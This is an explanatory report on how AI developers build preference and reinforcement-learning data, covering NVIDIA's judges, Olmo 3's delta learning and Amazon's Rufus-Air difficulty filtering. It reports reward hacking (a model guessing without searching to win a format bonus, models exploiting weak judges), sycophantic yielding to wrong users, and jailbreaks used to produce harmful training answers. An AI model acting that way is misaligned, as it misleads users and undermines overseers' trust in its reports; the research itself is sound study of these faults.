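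NVIDIA's later models were trained with more comparisons and more targeted data. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused Nano's preference data and had the judge compare every pair of answers to a prompt. For 16 answers, that would take 120 comparisons, whereas Nano's developers used 16. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built a larger judge on more training data, because stronger models had become better at exploiting the weaknesses of smaller judges. After each round of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA tested the model on internal chat benchmarks and gathered data aimed at the weaknesses it found. The judge could also follow written principles, so NVIDIA could change what the judge rewarded without retraining it on new labels.

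NVIDIA still collects preference data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October, it added new preference data to a mix similar to Ultra's and put more emphasis on language mixing, a fault in which a model slips from one language into another.

### Difficult pairs that nobody has to judge

A pair of answers can be difficult for a reward model even when the correct label is certain. Wang, Lee and colleagues used this to make training data without paying anyone to compare answers. They trained their reward model on 82,000 pairs, with about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3 after dropping pairs that annotators scored as ties. The remaining 36,000 or so included pairs they generated themselves.

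To make such a pair, they had a language model rewrite a prompt so that it was slightly off topic. For example, a prompt asking how to freeze bread without drying it out might become one asking how to bake bread that stays moist. A stronger model answers the rewritten prompt, and a weaker model answers the original. The dataset then presents both as answers to the original prompt and marks the weaker model's answer as the winner over a fluent, detailed answer to the wrong question.

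The stronger model has to write the bad answer. If strong models wrote all the good answers and weak models all the bad ones, a reward model could pick most winners by their polish, whether or not they answered the question. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that smaller reward models did tend to judge style more than overall quality. They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but that didn't work.

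These pairs avoid the noisy labels of near-ties. The reward model may score the two answers similarly, but the developer knows which is better from how it made the pair. But a developer can only make pairs for faults it has already thought of, and a reward model trained on thousands of off-topic answers may be no better at detecting a false date.

NVIDIA's synthetic safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano work in a similar way and cover the unsafe prompts that HelpSteer3 lacks. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is safe and the rejected answer is harmful. To get the harmful answers, NVIDIA either wrapped the request in a known jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safeguards) or asked directly and used an automatic classifier to pick out unsafe replies. For a harmless request, the preferred answer helps and the rejected one refuses. The harmless requests are needed because a judge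 trained only on harmful ones might learn to reward every refusal.

The safety pairs cover harmful requests far more heavily than a random sample of filtered chat would, and nobody has to compare the answers. But most of the pairs are probably easy to judge, because they set a safe reply against an openly harmful one. Known jailbreaks cover only attacks that somebody has already written down. People or models still have to look for borderline requests and new attacks, which is the purpose of red teaming.

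NVIDIA tested the same approach on a much narrower fault, in which Nano tried to call a tool, such as a search engine, that it didn't have. NVIDIA generated 32 answers to each of 2,000 maths and science problems and made about 50,000 preference pairs from them. In some pairs, an answer was marked as the worse one if it called a missing tool. After a short run of DPO, such calls fell from 8.3% to 0.7% of answers on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. About 10,000 pairs worked as well as 50,000, which is less surprising given that 50 training steps of 128 pairs use only 6,400. NVIDIA left this step out of the released model because reinforcement learning had achieved much the same result.

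### From general annotators to specialists

The people who do this work have changed too. In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of the workers who helped train its chatbot, Grok. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) reported that the company was shrinking its team of generalist "AI tutors" and planned to increase its specialist tutors tenfold. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), xAI cut about a third of a 1,500-person team while advertising for specialists in fields such as finance, medicine and safety.

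xAI spent the first months of 2026 recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, but by June it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Within days it was advertising for Chinese-language tutors, according to Liang's *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (2026). The team still included hundreds of experts at that point, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

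Other developers often hire through outside firms, sometimes at high rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour in October for attorneys to teach and grade models. About ten minutes of an attorney's time at that rate costs $70, which would also buy a million comparisons from Jev, the cheapest judge in the first section.

The market for this work has been uneven. Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Scale AI, which managed most of the HelpSteer3 annotators, cut dozens of jobs in early December 2026 from the team that serves leading AI developers. The company told reporters that it was restructuring the team and still investing in the business, according to Faisal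 (2026), *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

Much of what these professionals produce isn't preference labels. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a former journalist who took work through Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Each task took hours. An AI judge can apply such a list to any number of answers, so a few hours of an expert's work may shape thousands of cheap labels. Her next project was more ordinary. She graded real chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, on things like tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions.

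### Concentration on hard cases, or withdrawal from easy ones

A developer can make its workforce more specialised without buying more labels on hard cases. If it employs 900 generalists and 100 specialists and dismisses all the generalists, specialists rise from 10% to 100% of the workforce, but hard cases get the same number of human labels as before. Concentration would mean that hard cases receive a larger share of all labels, including those from AI judges. A rise in the number of human labels on hard cases would be a weaker but still useful sign.

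HelpSteer3 clearly shows that weaker sign. The number of specialist pairs rose by thousands while the number of general pairs doubled, so people were still labeling ordinary chat. NVIDIA chose specialists because it wanted feedback on more demanding tasks. Cheap AI labels probably weren't the main cause, since NVIDIA was already generating answers for the dataset in August 2024, long before the cheapest AI judges of 2026 existed.

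The evidence from xAI mostly shows withdrawal. The company certainly removed generalists. It promised ten times as many specialists, but the news reports don't give the starting number, so "hundreds of experts" in June 2026 could be a large increase or a small one. They also don't include how many comparisons those experts made, or whether an AI judge took over the work of the people who left. If one did, ordinary prompts may now get more labels than before the layoffs.

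NVIDIA's training runs show how human and AI labels can move in different directions. Its human labels shifted towards specialist fields, while its AI judge made thousands of comparisons at each step on prompts it had already seen. The human labels alone would therefore suggest concentration, but the AI comparisons soon outnumbered them, and the mix of prompts NVIDIA had put in the pool fixed how those comparisons were allocated.

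General prompts made up 82% of Meta's human comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% of NVIDIA's for HelpSteer3, but the two companies defined their categories differently and had different aims, so comparing these figures can't establish a wider shift. The best support for one is Lambert's observation that developers now use people largely to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. This suggests that human effort is moving towards hard cases, but it doesn't show how many preference labels are involved.

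### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of the available evidence comes from job advertisements and suppliers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having some of the strongest models. Mercor's clients have included both companies, according to 凤凰网, and Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the customers of Scale AI's frontier data team. This evidence shows that the three companies have paid for expert work, but not how many preference labels each kind of prompt received.

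Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Without it, outsiders couldn't work out what share of all labels went to hard or rare cases even if they knew what the specialists had worked on. Open models are only somewhat better documented. As of 2026, Lambert knows of none whose developer has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Secrecy about training methods is presumably one reason. Another is that data vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data.

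## Olmo 3: preference pairs made without labelling each one

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 discloses more than Meta or NVIDIA does. It released all the training data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists how many preference pairs came from each source of prompts. For just over half of the pairs behind Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, neither a person nor an AI judge compared the two answers. Ai2 had a strong model write one answer and a weak model write the other, and always marked the strong model's answer as better.

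This method is called delta learning, after the "delta", or gap, in quality between the two answers. Labelling takes no extra work, so the only work left is generating the answers.

### How Ai2 makes a pair

Ai2 gives each prompt to two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, writes the preferred answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, writes the rejected one. Ai2 then filters the preferred answers, for example removing those that mention another model's developer. It doesn't filter the rejected answers, because their mistakes may make the contrast more useful. Finally, it trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

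The size rule assumes that the larger model's answer is better, which is sometimes wrong. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, and its choice matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave about the same average test score (62.9%, against 63.4% with the size rule).

Ai2 turned to delta learning for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, when imitation stopped helping. Ai2 had already trained the model to copy good reasoning, and training it further on Qwen3-32B's answers made it worse. When Ai2 instead paired such answers with Qwen3-0.6B's and trained on the pairs with DPO, the seven-billion-parameter (7B) model's average score on ten tests rose from 70.1% to 72.7%.

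### Why the gap can matter more than the answers

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea by counting bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, averaged 5.9 per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers barely changed the original average. No answer in these pairs had as many headings as the model already wrote. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond either example.

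Geng and colleagues based their main experiment on Tülu 3, Ai2's post-training recipe from 2024. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had strong models answer 271,000 prompts, asked GPT-4o to score the answers, and paired the best answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. The scoring cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the partly trained 8B model, but took the preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 3B model averaged 57.5% over 11 tests, about the same as the 8B model's 57.2%. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average to 63.4%, compared with 63.0% for the original Tülu 3 pairs.

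They also proved a version of the claim for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Two "teachers" supply the preferred and rejected answers, and a "student" learns from them. Each has an alignment with the correct rule, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. If the better teacher's alignment is a, the worse teacher's is b and the student's is s, the student can improve when

(a − b) × (1 − s²) > s × e

where e measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Take teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, who are right about 67% and 60% of the time, and a student at 0.8, who is right about 80% of the time. The left side is 0.072, so the student can improve if e is below 0.09. Teachers at 0.9 and 0.7 would give the same left side, because only the gap between them counts. In a model with very many parameters, unrelated errors rarely line up, so e is usually small.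 Training must also stop in time, before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

Geng and colleagues made pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the preferred answers added little once they were as good as the trained model's own. Two combinations made the trained model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. DPO often makes rejected answers less likely, and these were probably much better than anything the trained model would have written.

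Labels on obvious winners can still be useful in DPO, even though the case for labelling near-ties holds that they add almost nothing. Whether a pair is a near-tie depends on the scores of the model in training, and DPO scores an answer by how far its probability has moved since training began. At the start no probability has moved, so DPO treats every pair as a tie, however obvious the winner is to a reader. A wide quality gap also makes a label assigned without judging the pair more likely to be right. Some methods for selecting pairs look for large quality gaps too.

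### What went into the preference data

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides the 260,000 pairs for the 7B Instruct model into 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns. The two answers in each multi-turn pair differ only in the final turn, which a stronger model wrote for one and a weaker model wrote for the other, so nobody judged these pairs either.

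The judged pairs also needed a wide gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. Ai2 first updated its older method with a newer judge and stronger models to write the answers, but this did no better than its old preference data (55.4% against 55.5% on average over nine tests). Ai2 suspected that all the answers were now too good to differ much, so it made sure that a weak model always supplied some of them and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The average rose to 57.4%.

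Delta pairs alone reached 57.6%, and the two kinds together 60.4%. About 70% of that 2.8-point gain came from one test, BigBench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Over the other eight tests, the combination beat delta pairs alone by one point.

Ai2 drew the prompts for both kinds of pair from one pool, which came mostly from its fine-tuning data. Adding up the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list gives these shares:

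| Kind of prompt | Instruct (259,922 pairs) | Think (200,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 11.8% | 21.2% |
| Instructions to follow exactly | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| Code | 16.0% | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| Science | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| Safety | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Mixed prompts from older preference datasets | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| Conversations with several turns | 3.8% | none |
| Other, including non-English prompts | 9.2% | 12.5% |

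Ai2 designed Instruct for everyday questions, but everyday chat makes up a smaller share of its preference pairs than of Think's. Ai2 set these shares more by test scores than by expected use. It began with 100,000 prompts drawn almost uniformly at random, measured the effect of each kind of prompt, designed nine mixes by hand, and chose the one that worked best in its experiments. Adding more prompts of one kind didn't always improve the matching skill, and adding code prompts lowered scores on code tests.

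After reading the data, Ai2 decided early that at most 35% of prompts should come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Ettinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

Safety examples made up 10% of the Instruct preference pairs, up from 5% of the fine-tuning examples, partly because Ai2 left logic puzzles and tool use out of the preference stage. The Think data had less safety material, with only 927 prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or question, compared with 40,701 from WildChat. Despite the larger share of safety data in Instruct, the 7B Instruct model's safety score barely moved during the preference stage (from 89.5% to 89.9%), and the 32B Instruct model's fell from 92.1% to 88.9%. One possible reason is that a model's size predicts whether its answer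 is safe less reliably than whether its code works.

Not having to label each pair didn't lead Ai2 to make more of them. The Instruct set is slightly smaller than Tülu 3's, for which GPT-4o had scored the responses to every prompt. In tests with delta pairs, scores for general chat and logic puzzles levelled off or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, though competition maths kept improving for longer. Ai2 therefore tuned the number of pairs like any other training setting.

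### More agreement with users who are wrong

Delta learning transfers whatever differs consistently between the two models, including traits the developer never meant to teach. Blank and colleagues studied one such trait, sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects.

Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy with a two-turn test. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in many subjects. The user then objects with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The test used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

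| Preference training of the 7B Instruct model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None yet (fine-tuning only) | 12.5% |
| Full Olmo 3 mix | 31.6% |
| Judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Delta pairs only | 38.1% |
| Delta pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The rate therefore rose from about 12% to 32% during the preference stage and was 33% after reinforcement learning. For delta pairs alone, Blank and colleagues report 35% in their main text and the 38.1% above in their detailed results, both higher than the rate for the full mix.

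The reversed labels show that the direction of the preference matters, but reversing them isn't a remedy. The model trained on the reversed labels fell from 56% to 39% accuracy on the full MMLU, largely because more of its answers ran past the length limit or gave no clear choice.

Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, had a sycophancy rate of 13.6%, while Qwen3-0.6B's was only 0.6%. The trained model ended up far more sycophantic than either, much as Llama wrote far more headings than its examples contained. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of teachers from three model families. They compared each trained model's sycophancy rate with

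ln( rate of the preferred teacher / rate of the rejected teacher )

The researchers chose this ratio because DPO scores answers by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between the trained models (R² = 0.76). A sycophantic teacher does little harm if the other teacher is more sycophantic. For example, Ai2's older OLMo 2 32B gave way 27% of the time, and OLMo 2 7B did so 46% of the time. Training Olmo 3 to prefer the 32B model's answers to the 7B model's left Olmo 3's rate almost unchanged, at 11.9%.

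Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Training the model to imitate only the preferred answers raised it to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

Tülu 3 allows a comparison with the same prompts and starting model. In Ai2's original version, with GPT-4o scoring answers from many models, the preference stage lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with delta pairs from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They changed both the source of the answers and how they chose between them, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A judge alone might not have helped much, since GPT-4o mostly agreed with the size rule in the earlier test.

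The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. After the preference stage, the rate at which the Instruct model gave way ranged from 0% for one objection to 92% for another. Delta learning made Olmo 3 more likely to yield to a vague objection, but when the user named a specific wrong answer, the model gave way about 97% of the time both before and after the preference stage. Blank and colleagues tested only 7B and 8B students, and only on multiple-choice questions.

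### Why inspecting suspicious examples didn't help

Blank and colleagues searched the data and found no pair in which a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, so a developer could not have fixed the problem by removing such pairs. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with several turns. In 11 of those, the user corrected a fact, and both answers complied with the request.

They then had Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, rate how much each answer agreed with the user's view. The preferred answers agreed very slightly less than the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A person reading these pairs would expect training on them to make a model less sycophantic.

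Next they tried an automatic filter that doesn't depend on what the text appears to mean. They measured how Olmo 3's internal activations on the test questions changed during DPO, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers in each pair matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different fault by 63%.

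Another method looked for the 25,000 delta pairs most likely to encourage sycophancy. Training on them raised the rate by less than three percentage points compared with 25,000 random pairs, and with Olmo 3's own training settings it made no difference. The number of pairs mattered much more:

| Random delta pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
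| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The signal that causes sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. About 75,000 ordinary-looking pairs were enough to produce as much sycophancy as the full mix, so a developer could discard most of the data without making the model less sycophantic.

This is a serious difficulty for any plan to save money by inspecting only suspicious examples. Such a plan depends on harm being concentrated in particular examples and on those examples being recognizable, and neither seems to be true of Olmo 3's delta pairs. Cheaper labels wouldn't have solved the problem either, since Sonnet 5 rated every pair and the problem didn't show up in its ratings.

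Testing the models would have worked better than reading the pairs. The two-turn test takes 22,000 short conversations to run on both teachers, less than a tenth of the number of pairs in the dataset. It would have revealed the gap between 13.6% and 0.6% before Ai2 made any pairs. The developer can test the trained model in the same way. But these tests find only traits that someone thought to measure, and targeted inspection is still useful for faults in individual examples, such as a dangerous answer marked as preferred.

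Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates. They say the realistic way to do this is to have a judge choose among answers from many models. The judged half of Olmo 3's data used 23 models and still raised the sycophancy rate to 21%, so this method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Weaker gains from a single pair of models

A study from October 2026 casts doubt on the benefits of delta learning as well. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took the preference data for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model. They also tried nine answer-writing models without a judge, using the models' test scores to decide whose answer to prefer. The table gives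 the change in average score over seven tests, in percentage points:

| Model trained | Many models with a judge | One pair of models (average of five pairs) | Nine models without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

They also trained OLMo 2 1B, the model for which Ai2 had built the data. The judged pairs raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The best model pair was Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3, but it added only 0.67 points.

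Curci and colleagues blame shortcuts. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 40%. Someone who always guessed that the answer with bullet points was the preferred one, and tossed a coin when both or neither had them, would be right 70% of the time. In general, if the two models use a feature at rates p and q, the accuracy of this guess is

½ + ½ × |p − q|

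The trained model can lower its DPO loss by learning to use bullet points without learning to write better responses. More pairs from the same two models won't help, because those models differ in the same habits throughout. When the pairs come from many models, the habits vary from pair to pair and are a less reliable guide to which response is preferred.

The data contained clues to which answer was preferred, including length. Qwen3-32B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 81% of pairs, while the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of the judged pairs. Pairs of OLMo 2 models gave poor results even though their answers were similar in length, so length wasn't the only clue. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the preferred from the rejected answers on a set of school maths problems. Curci and colleagues didn't remove these clues and retrain, so they haven't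 proved that the clues caused the weak results. The gains from using nine models support their explanation, but were still well below the gains from judged data.

As a precaution, Ai2 dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. It also trained a different kind of student. Delta learning's clearest successes came from 7B and 8B models that had been fine-tuned but not preference-trained, whereas most of the models that Curci and colleagues trained were already finished chat models. Geng and colleagues had also found small gains, of about 0.4 to 1.2 points, when they trained finished Llama models.

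That can't be the whole explanation, because judged data improved several of the same finished models by around three points, and OLMo 2 1B was not a finished model. The October study makes it doubtful that one pair of models can generally replace a judge and a varied set of answers, though it does not refute the finding that two weak answers can improve a stronger model. Ai2's own results at 7B are more favourable, since delta pairs and judged pairs performed almost equally well, but Ai2 still used GPT-4.1 to judge nearly half of the final data.

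## Rufus-Air: no new human labels, and training prompts filtered by difficulty

An AI judge still compared the answers in nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, but Amazon trained Rufus-Air, a language model it documented in September 2026, mostly without preference labels. In most stages, a program or an AI judge marked each answer right or wrong. Most of this marking took much less compute than generating the answers, so Amazon chose prompts by how often the model already solved them. It dropped prompts that were too easy and, in most stages, those the model never solved.

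### Eight stages, with the softest rewards last

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight training stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced. The first stage fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. The other seven used reinforcement learning to improve, in order, reasoning, competitive programming, instruction following, general tool use, software work in a terminal, web search and the quality of open-ended answers.

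Amazon commissioned no new human annotation, but the recipe still depends on earlier human work. People wrote many of the maths problems and solutions, and the team wrote a starter list of instructions by hand. Other language models wrote many of the answers in the public datasets.

The order of the stages mostly reflects how easily the model could reward hack, which means learning to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Maths and programming came first because a program that compares the final answer with a known solution is hard to exploit. The reward model for open-ended answers is easier to exploit, and putting it last limits how long the model trains against its weaknesses. Instruction following came early, even though an AI judge marks part of it, because the model was already close to the desired behaviour and could gain little from reward hacking.

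In the web search stage, Chang and colleagues at first gave a bonus for presenting a final answer in the right format, and the model learned to hack this bonus by guessing without searching. They then removed the bonus and gave positive rewards only to attempts with at least two successful tool calls.

### When a prompt teaches nothing

Most of the reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

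(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p. All G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group, which does give a learning signal, is

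1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 95% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) points out that, with eight answers, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones is at least one half for any success rate between about 8% and 92%. This is a good reason to drop prompts the model almost always or almost never solves, but little reason to prefer a prompt it solves half the time to one it solves 30% of the time.

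Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger case for prompts of middling difficulty. They measure how far the current model is from the ideal one on a given prompt, and relate this distance to p(1−p)/(2β²), where p is the model's success rate on the prompt and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The factor p(1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5, also appears in the argument for labelling near-ties. But the formula approximates the distance well only when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1, the exact distance is 4.3 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 5.3 for one it solves 1% of the time. The model may have just as much to learn from a hard prompt, but it seldom produces a correct answer to learn from.

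When rewards are cheap, generating answers becomes the main cost, so developers can save money by filtering out prompts whose answers can't teach the model anything. They can also measure difficulty cheaply by running the model on each prompt several times and counting the correct answers. If each mark cost $1, marking eight attempts at each of the 36,614 candidate questions for the web search stage would cost about $293,000 before any training.

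### What the filters removed

The thresholds varied by stage:

| Stage | Too easy | Too hard | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Model solves it over 80% of the time | Model never solves it, or a stronger model never does | 121,161 assembled |
| Competitive programming | Model solves it in all four tries | A stronger model never solves it | 29,405 kept |
| Following instructions | Model succeeds in over 80% of eight tries | A stronger model fails all four tries | About 14,000 single prompts and 13,000 conversations kept |
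| General tool use | Model solves it reliably | Model never solves it | About 2,000 of 10,000 kept |
| Software work | Model solves it reliably | Model never solves it | About 4,000 kept |
| Web search | Model solves it in at least four of eight tries | Model fails all eight tries | About 2,200 of 36,614 kept |
| Open-ended quality | No difficulty filter | No difficulty filter | 75,815 of 112,052 kept |

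In the web search stage, Chang and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer from memory, about a quarter of the total. The model solved 31.4% of the rest in all eight attempts and 15.5% in none. By subtraction, it solved roughly 45% between four and seven times. Most of those would also have given groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, but a single attempt can take 100 tool calls, so the team kept only the harder questions that the model sometimes solved.

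The filters remove many of the hardest prompts as well as the easiest. Some of the hardest should be removed. *LongZero* (2026), which trained models on questions they had generated themselves, found that the questions a model always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact. Chang and colleagues used stronger open models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to check that a problem had a solution, but this check also removes sound problems that the stronger model can't solve.

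The filter also drops some prompts that the model can occasionally solve. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight tries, and the question would be dropped. Yet a training group of 16 answers to that question would have a 56% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers. For competitive programming, Chang and colleagues kept problems that the model had failed in all four tries and trained with 64 answers per problem, which makes a rare success much more likely to appear.

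Difficulty also depends on how much the model may write. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising GPT-OSS-120B's output limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. A developer who tests prompts with a short limit may therefore discard problems that the model could solve with a longer one.

The reasoning stage also filtered prompts during training. For each batch of 256 prompts, the system tried 1,024 and kept only those with between one and 12 correct answers out of 16. As the model improves, prompts it used to fail can start to produce a mix of correct and incorrect answers, but training can use them only if they passed the first filter. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard prompts often stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable, so testing prompts before training can't show which ones will eventually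 be useful.

### Does difficulty filtering work?

Chang and colleagues report gains at most stages, such as a rise from 68.6% to 75.9% on LiveCodeBench, but they don't report a comparison run without the filter. Other experiments test filtering more directly, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers measure the resources used.

The filter that runs during training comes from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its dynamic sampling discards each prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this filter, the last of several changes to the training method, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. The model generated more answers per step but needed fewer steps, so total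 training time hardly changed.

Filtering prompts once before training may help less than filtering them throughout. Bae and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on maths problems. When they filtered the problems once, using the starting model's success rate, the average score over five tests was 26.3%, the same as with no filter. When they filtered throughout training and removed both the easiest and the hardest problems, the average rose by 4.2 points. Most of Rufus-Air's prompts were filtered before training, though the reasoning, general tool use and software stages also included filtering during training.

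*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at an equal number of generated tokens, including those in discarded answers. On this measure, dynamic sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on small Qwen3 models. *DAPO*'s better result may partly reflect a different way of counting. When a system has to wait for its longest answers anyway, generating extra ones adds proportionally less time than tokens. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling substantially increased the compute required and limited further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

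Singh and colleagues also tested a filter that needs less compute because it predicts a prompt's success rate before the model writes anything. From 24 candidate prompts, it picks the six with predicted success rates closest to 50% and two others at random. On the main pool of maths problems, the filter improved two models' accuracy by 1.7 and 0.8 points and made no significant difference to four others.

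The share of mixed groups rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but the settings with the largest increases didn't have the largest accuracy gains. The filter tended to help when the model was likely to fail most of the candidates. In those cases, choosing prompts with a success rate near 50% meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the result in five of six tests for which Singh and colleagues had preregistered predictions. When they aimed the filter at a 25% success rate instead, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on one model and 1.0 point lower on the other.

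If the rule holds for larger models, it casts some doubt on the web search filter. The model solved more than half of the questions on average, so keeping those it solved one to three times out of eight shifted training towards harder questions. But Singh and colleagues tested maths problems on models with at most four billion parameters, and an attempt at a search question takes far more compute. Even where their filter helped, most of its advantage was gone at twice the training budget, and training without a filter but with a better-tuned learning rate scored within half a point of the filtered run.

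In *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), training on the hardest tenth of a set of school maths problems raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points, compared with three to 15 points for the easiest tenth. This seems to conflict with the other experiments, but the "hard" problems here overlap with the "intermediate" ones there. The problems were easy for the models overall, so even the hardest tenth included many that they sometimes solved. With one four-billion-parameter model, 34% of groups from the hardest tenth were mixed, compared with 4% from the easiest.

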